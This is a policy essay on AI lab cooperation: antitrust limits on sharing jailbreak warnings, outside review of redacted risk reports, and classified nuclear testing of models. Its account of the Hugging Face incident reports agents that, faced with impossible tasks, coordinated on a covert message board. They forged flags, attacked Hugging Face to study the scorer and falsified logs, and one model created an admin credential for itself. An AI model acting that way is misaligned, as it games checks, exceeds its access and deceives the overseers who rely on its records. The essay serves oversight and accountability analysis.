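Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever their benefits, including price-fixing, dividing up a market and bare agreements to limit output. Courts judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against its harms.

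Exchanging information can be illegal even without an explicit agreement. Suppose three labs tell each other that they will release their next models in June. Each then knows that it can spend less on finishing sooner, or charge more for its current model until June, without losing customers to a rival's surprise release. Customers may be no better off than if the labs had agreed on the date. A court may also treat the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement.

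A warning about a jailbreak tells a rival how an attack works, but the rival still has to decide alone what to sell, when and at what price. If anything, the warning helps the rival stay in business. The legal difficulty comes from reports that mix technical threat information with business plans. For example, an incident report might explain that an attack succeeded against an unreleased model, but also that the model is due in March and that the lab may postpone it.

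### What the government already allows

A similar problem arose in cybersecurity, where companies were reluctant to tell competitors about attacks on their computer networks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break that law because the information is technical. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the statement covered information such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, and contrasted it with prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans.

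An AI lab can use the statement as a guide to what it may say about a jailbreak, but it gets limited protection. The agencies described how they expected to use their own powers, and they could not bind the courts, state governments or private companies that might sue.

Congress gave stronger protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a company that does so is exempt from antitrust liability for the exchange and keeps its trade-secret protection and legal privilege. The public cannot obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests, and federal agencies may use what they receive only for cybersecurity.

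To qualify for these protections, a company must remove from an indicator, before sharing it, any information that isn't directly related to the threat and that the company knows identifies a specific person. It can do this by reviewing the indicator or by using software. The Act doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists and competitive plans.

Congress wrote the Act for attacks on computer systems, so it fits some AI incidents better than others. It defines a threat as an unauthorised attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face clearly meets that definition, and so would the theft of a lab's model weights. The pathogen jailbreak is harder to fit because the user doesn't break into anything, and the system works normally except that the model answers a question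 it should refuse. Distillation is uncertain because the Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and the labs describe distillation as a violation of their terms. A lawyer could argue that a large copying operation is not an ordinary consumer, but relying on that argument would be risky for a lab.

Companies can't count on the Act lasting, either. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress restored it in November until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again, and a law signed on 3 February retroactively renewed it until the end of September, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Congress then extended it until 11 December 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to protect free speech, as the main obstacle to a long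 renewal. Industry groups that want the Act renewed say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for AI-related software vulnerabilities, depends on its protections. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate has not agreed to it.

Companies no longer have the general guidance they once used for joint projects. In 2000, the two agencies issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements they would not normally challenge. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The law did not change, but lawyers lost a convenient way to assure clients that a project was safe. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that Andrew Ferguson,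 who became FTC chairman under President Trump, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on one in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### The Banks-Schiff bill

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an antitrust exemption written for AI. The stated purpose of their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is to settle how antitrust law applies to sharing information about "artificial intelligence frontier model risks". Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the same bill in the House.

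The bill would cover several dangers that fit poorly under the 2015 Act. A software trade association quoted by Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control over AI systems, and threats from foreign adversaries. The bill would therefore cover the pathogen jailbreak much more clearly than the Act does. The same is true of distillation, which the sponsors emphasise most. In statements published by Rep. George Whitesides's office, Schiff spoke of stopping foreign theft of American technology, and Banks described AI as a race that the United States must not lose.

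According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would remain illegal. A company would have to prove that its conduct fell within the antitrust exemption and give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action. It would lose protection if it acted in bad faith or coordinated on anything outside the listed risks.

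The bill appears to permit "coordinated action" that goes beyond exchanging warnings. PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, describes a way for companies to share information and coordinate "limited delays or restrictions" in response to a defined risk. In the pathogen case, the labs might use this to switch off a vulnerable feature at the same time while they repaired it. A lab that did so alone might lose customers to a rival with the same flaw. But the longer the delay lasts and the more products it affects, the more it resembles an agreement to limit output. According to the summary, courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased the security risk.

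The bill's progress is hard to follow because its supporters tried to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption there earlier in the year. At about the same time, a source told reporters that the Banks-Schiff bill had become part of the defence bill, according to NDTV Profit. But the defence bill still had to pass. The Senate had failed to begin debate on its version in July. By late November, negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a common text, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Neither September report shows whether the exemption will survive those negotiations.

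### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei opened a wider dispute on 12 September 2026 with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that labs in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to development. In an example from Holland & Knight, if a model could break into software without help at a certain rate of success, its developer would have to pass agreed safety tests before developing it further. The labs might also limit how much computing power they used for training, or how much they relied on AI systems to build better ones.

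Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support", and in a footnote he mentioned government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. His proposal for embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access close to an employee's, doesn't need a waiver because any lab can admit them without its competitors' agreement. Anthropic committed to doing so on its own.

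Accounts of the waiver differ. PYMNTS, a business news site, calls it a narrow waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety measures. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), describes it as permission for rival labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. These descriptions are partly compatible, because a waiver limited to a few companies and a single subject is narrow but can still permit an agreement that antitrust law would otherwise forbid.

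OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic about the need for a waiver. Its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for one. He compared the work to airlines cooperating on safety. Google's position is less clear, but in July one of its executives welcomed the Banks-Schiff bill for giving companies clear rules on sharing threat intelligence and working together on standards.

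Ferguson was the most prominent opponent of an exemption. He said he would be "deeply suspicious" of any such request and that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging". He meant that the largest labs might help write expensive safety rules and then use their joint influence to keep smaller competitors out. His objection applies even if the labs are honest about the danger, because large companies might sincerely prefer a test that happens to be easy for them and unaffordable for a startup. Some smaller technology companies have raised the same worry about the waiver.

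Stanley Woodward, by then in charge of antitrust at the Justice Department, was more encouraging. He suggested that existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, referred to the 2014 cybersecurity statement, and promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. His department was also considering new guidance. Companies can already describe a joint project to the department in advance and receive a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge it. Such a letter could approve an exchange like the Forum's in detail, though it would not prevent a private lawsuit.

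Two Biden administration officials agreed with their successors that no exemption was necessary. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who headed antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said companies don't need to coordinate to make their own products safe, and that the law doesn't forbid legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Hanley and Rao went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and called the industry's request a ruse.

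In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the opinions of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that uncertainty could discourage useful cooperation but preferred to leave the law unchanged.

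The two sides were often talking about different things. Kanter and Woodward defended existing law on the grounds that it permits collaboration on safety. That is a good answer to a lab that wants to share a jailbreak with its rivals, but it doesn't address Amodei's question about limits on development. His case for a waiver also does little to establish whether the Forum needs one for its present work.

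### Sharing a warning and agreeing to slow down

The pathogen case shows how small steps can take an exchange from clearly lawful to probably unlawful. The assessments below apply Mondaq's and Holland & Knight's distinctions, but a court would look at the details of each arrangement.

| What the labs do | Example | Likely position under American antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Share a technical warning | One lab sends the jailbreak to its rivals' safety staff | Usually lawful |
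| Develop a test together | The labs build a common test for such attacks | Usually lawful if each decides for itself how to use the results |
| Adopt a common standard | The labs agree that models should pass the test before release | Depends on its effects, especially on companies that had no say in it |
| Exchange business plans | The labs tell each other when their next models are due | Risky, even without an agreement |
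| Slow down together | The labs agree that none of them will release a stronger model before spring | May be illegal whatever the motive |

The common standard is the hardest of these to judge. It can improve safety, because without it a lab that tests carefully would lose time to one that doesn't. But whoever sets the passing score also influences when a competitor can sell its product. The labs could reduce this risk by letting outsiders help write the standard, publishing the reasons for it and leaving each company free to exceed or reject it. One of the Chamber's experts suggested using a standard-setting organisation, which would fit within existing law.

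A joint slowdown is different because its purpose is to reduce output. Its supporters may be right that the public would gain more from time to make dangerous systems safe than from an earlier product, but American courts have rejected similar arguments. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the society could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. A member of the Chamber's panel cited this case as a reason agencies and courts may have no power to balance safety against lost competition.

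Any lab can avoid the problem by slowing down alone, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it paused part of its training after the Hugging Face attack. Labs may also jointly ask the government for a rule that applies to everyone, since American law protects joint lobbying. If Congress or a regulator then required all developers to pass certain tests before training a stronger model, the labs would need no private agreement.

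Agency guidance would probably settle what the Forum's members may tell each other about jailbreaks, attackers and dangerous capabilities. It would give a voluntary slowdown much less protection, because officials can promise not to sue but cannot stop a customer or competitor from suing. Companies that lose such a suit must pay three times the damage they caused. Reliable protection for a joint limit on development would require an act of Congress, and most of the officials and experts who have commented so far would advise against one.

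## Can outsiders check a lab's safety claims without publishing its secrets?

Labs that warn each other about flaws or agree on a common test still have to trust each other's results, and the public has to trust them all. One remedy is for a lab to show everything to an outsider who promises to keep its secrets but may say publicly whether its claims are accurate.

### How review with redaction works

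The method has four steps:

1. The lab writes a full report on a model's risks, including details of training and testing that it would not publish.
2. An outside reviewer signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the report and questions the lab's staff.
3. The lab publishes the report with redactions, meaning that it removes the protected passages.
4. The reviewer publishes an opinion on the lab's conclusions, and on whether the redactions hide anything that would change them.

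Without the last step, a reader can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a training recipe or an alarming test result.

Trade-secret law lets a lab share its secrets with outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, which normally counts as one of the reasonable steps that keep a trade secret protected. Publication ends that protection. In a 1984 case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to a federal agency, the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right. A confidentiality agreement can also cover information that isn't a trade secret, such as the wording of the pathogen attack, but it can't give a reviewer without clearance access to classified biological facts.

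### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic tried the method in 2025 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The report under review (introduced in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding a weakness in the code it writes or corrupting the training data of its successor. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its summer 2025 models was very low but not fully negligible.

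METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft, with its proposed redactions and replacement wording marked. Anthropic also shared a review by its internal stress-testing team, sample data from earlier alignment assessments, and the evidence it used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

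METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability and that METR knew of every tool that could make the model more capable. To catch misrepresentations, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time it published, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency.

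Anthropic first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This matters because a model that loses points for what it writes there may learn to leave out its bad intentions, and the lab's monitors would then miss them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR raised 23 issues in an earlier version of its review, six of them significant, and 12 in the published version, three of them significant.

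The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how one generation differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers knew the rest of the text was complete. METR judged the redactions by their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It agreed that the missing details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

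The only redactions that mattered to METR's own conclusions concerned how much Opus 4 differed from the models before and after it, including an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. The final report says that METR received the estimate but omits the figure. The public therefore has to trust METR's account of what the figure implies, and METR had to trust Anthropic for the figure itself because it could not directly verify it.

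METR was free to disagree in public. It argued that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning that monitors could catch, and that Anthropic was too confident its tests would expose this. It still accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low. Anthropic read the review before publication to check for confidential information, and METR reports that this led to no changes.

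METR and Anthropic have since repeated the exercise several times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again supplied the unredacted text, and METR reviewed two successive versions of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

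### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

An incident is harder to review than a report because the lab may not yet know what happened. The attack on Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a known weakness. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, each meant to work alone. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves a break-in. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

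Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that they all fetched software from the same internal store, and one of them used it to set up a message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they worked out how to forge the flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a forgery. OpenAI had never switched that check on. Roughly 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

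Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. They were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the planned repairs, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

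OpenAI supplied the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work, with their raw chains of thought. It planned a two-day visit, but when the investigators' drafts pointed to gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all. The extra time let the team correct mistakes. Until the third visit, for instance, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was part of an agent's name.

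The investigators could not question the unreleased model that was mostly responsible, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for about 5% of the activity. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the team left much of the analysis to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

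In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified evidence by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The examples the team found were small and obvious tests, and Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. But METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler forgeries. A lab that hands over every record can still mislead its reviewers if its models have tampered with those records.

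OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the team included labeled paraphrases of others. The public version also omits some quantities. The report states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing further that was important to the conclusions.

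OpenAI published its own account on the same day, at 37 pages to METR and Redwood's 91 (Fortune, 2026). It covers matters that the outsiders had no permission to assess. For example, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, and that another internal model used key material they had left behind to make itself a new administrator credential. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security firm CrowdStrike among the advisers the company engaged to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication. Their work therefore supports OpenAI's description of how the agents behaved, but not of how its security failed.

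### Evaluators inside the lab

Outsiders at OpenAI before July might have noticed the message boards, which agents had been using in training since May. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual external test, done on a finished model shortly before release, could not have caught such an incident. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

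Amodei's September essay proposed much the same access for embedded evaluators, who would observe a lab's models during training and talk to its staff. They would publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised its assessors "editorial independence".

The labs were less generous in the negotiations that followed, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both labs wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The parties also discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work and forbidding evaluators to work at two labs at once. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what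 to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

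OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

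The terms of the other two pilots are public in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, due to start in early December, on how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. These terms can be set beside those of the two earlier cases:

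| Review | What the lab can remove | What the reviewer can say about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's 2025 report | Confidential information | Whether the redactions were justified and whether they affect its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Whether OpenAI removed anything important without agreed wording to describe it |
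| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

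Under another rule in Apollo's agreement, the evaluators can publish what an OpenAI employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that. The rule protects the company from gossip, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence its own staff provide.

Contact with staff is the most disputed part of the programme. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to speak to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI answers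 that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", the standard Altman promised in September.

Employees also have reason to be careful about what they tell outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said it remained committed to working with external assessors. Whoever is right, evaluators who depend on candid conversations will learn less from employees who think they could be dismissed for talking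 to them.

### The White House accord and the law

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI has presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. But the accord is voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate.

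California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models. Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

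This resembles the first and third steps of the review method. The Act does not require anyone outside the company to read the original, so nobody has to tell the public whether the redactions matter. Developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Act exempts both from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them by request.

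The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 gave officials a stronger right by letting the attorney general ask to see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Lawmakers rewrote the Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law.

In the European Union, regulators can demand documents about general-purpose AI models. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for what is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The EU's separate rules on public access to documents let the Commission refuse to release a document if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding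 public interest favours disclosure.

Unlike METR, European officials can insist on seeing an unredacted original. But METR told the public what it thought of Anthropic's redactions, and Article 78 does not require officials to do anything similar.

### Objections to letting the lab set the terms

Critics worry most that labs will redact too much. Reuters quotes a person with knowledge of past dealings who says that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The usual reply is that the reviewer can say when a redaction matters, and METR's first review shows that this can work. But such a statement covers only the reviewer's own conclusions. A researcher who wants to study how the agents at OpenAI reasoned has only thirty raw passages, even if METR describes the rest honestly.

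A bigger gap in Transluce's terms is that it may test at least one internal-only model but cannot publish anything about it. An internal-only model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found warning signs in such a model, it would report them to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the complete findings. This is better than reporting to no one, since the committee is independent of OpenAI's executives, but rival labs and the public would still not be told.

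The dependence on goodwill also affects what reviewers write. METR and Redwood acknowledge that when they drafted their report on the attack, they were aware that a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They say this influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI did widen their access when they complained of gaps, and Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Such disclosures show a lab's reluctance but don't oblige it to grant access.

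Courts can check a lab's safety claims without publishing its secrets. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In a lawsuit, the state can demand internal documents, and a judge can keep any trade secrets in them under seal. Lawsuits are slow and usually start after the damage, but the lab doesn't choose which questions it is asked.

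Labs also fear that evaluators will leak their secrets. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Barring evaluators from working at two labs at once would reduce the risk, but would also prevent them from comparing labs. Even without such a bar, an evaluator who finds the pathogen flaw at one lab and suspects it at another normally can't warn the second, because the confidentiality agreement with the first forbids it. The first lab would have to send the warning itself.

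Evaluators also differ in their financial ties to the labs. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. Transluce accepts no fee either, and OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. On the day Anthropic announced that partnership, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter states that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess, a condition Accenture appears to fail.

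Under the letter, labs can pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because a consultancy that hopes for a second contract may soften its findings anyway. Nonprofits that refuse fees avoid this problem but need donors, and METR's commitments of about $71 million over six months are small beside the $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A levy on all frontier labs, paid into a fund they don't control, would let evaluators earn a living without having to please the company they examine, but collecting it would probably require a law.

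## How can classified knowledge be used to test a private model?

Private evaluators such as METR can read a lab's trade secrets under a confidentiality agreement, but they may be unable to tell whether a model's advice about a weapon would work. Government weapons experts can tell because they know classified information, but they can't legally explain their judgement to most of the lab's engineers, who lack clearance. Those engineers have the model and could fix it, but the company doesn't want to give the model, its most valuable property, to a government office.

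Asking a model a question can disclose a secret. Suppose a government physicist wants to find out whether a model can supply a difficult step in a weapon design. If she types the question into the AI lab's ordinary service, it passes through the lab's computers and may show which step is difficult. She could ask only unclassified questions, but these may miss the abilities that matter most. Or the lab could install a copy of the model on a system approved for classified information, but this adds another copy that someone could steal.

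### The nuclear safeguard

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, began working together in April 2024 and found a way around part of this problem. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies that October to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

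For a year, NNSA staff ran adversarial tests on Claude in a secure environment. They used what they learned to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company. Anthropic could then look for these signs without being told the secrets behind them.

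Anthropic's engineers turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. NNSA supplied a few examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, some concerning and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. The engineers then made changes and repeated the cycle.

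FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. A set of 300 would then contain about 219 concerning prompts and only 81 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

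A perfect score on 81 harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in fifty would have about a one-in-five chance of achieving it. Even that small error rate matters, since hardly anyone who asks about nuclear physics wants to build a bomb. If 100,000 people asked Claude about nuclear subjects and ten had bad intentions, such a classifier would flag nine or ten dangerous conversations and about 2,000 innocent ones.

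Anthropic next ran the classifier on a share of its real traffic, where it did produce false positives. After events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, had enough context to classify these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This made the blind test fair, but it also meant the testers weren't trying to get past the classifier. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but doesn't give error rates.

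Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier protects anything. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to guard if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. However, a model might work out something dangerous from public facts, as people without access to secrets have done. Her objection does point to a gap in the published figures, which measure how well the classifier recognises a dangerous question but not whether Claude could answer it. NNSA's year of testing should have given the agency an idea of that, but Anthropic's account doesn't report what the agency found.

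Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other labs could build similar safeguards with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Those companies may be able to copy the software quickly, but they would also need NNSA to check their results to get the same assurance.

### Secrets that a model works out for itself

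In the United States, information normally becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone creates it, whether that person works in a government laboratory or is a student using a public library. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”* describes two cases in which the government applied this doctrine. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Three years later, the journalist Howard Morland used public information and interviews to write an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it explained together ideas that nobody had disclosed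 together before. A judge provisionally barred the magazine from publishing it. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine.

A language model also combines public facts. Zhang and Henderson think that a model that outputs instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating restricted data, even if its training data contained no secrets. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers and filters the output, perhaps only the answers are born secret. The weights might be born secret too if the developer releases them and users can extract the information. This prediction rests on an old case that doesn't bind other courts.

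The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Zhang and Henderson warn that a lab's own public statements about nuclear risk could help the government prove that the lab had reason to believe this. If they are right, the law gives labs an incentive to keep quiet about a danger they have noticed.

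The rule also makes testing harder. If a model produces restricted data during a test, NNSA can't simply send the transcript to engineers who lack clearance to show them what went wrong. A lab that tests alone can't look up what is restricted, so it may not know which answers to block. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a regular procedure for evaluations, because private talks with officials might work for a few large labs but not for smaller developers.

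The pathogen case is legally simpler because a dangerous biological fact is not automatically classified if the lab's model produces it independently. But the lab still needs someone with the right knowledge to tell it how dangerous the fact is.

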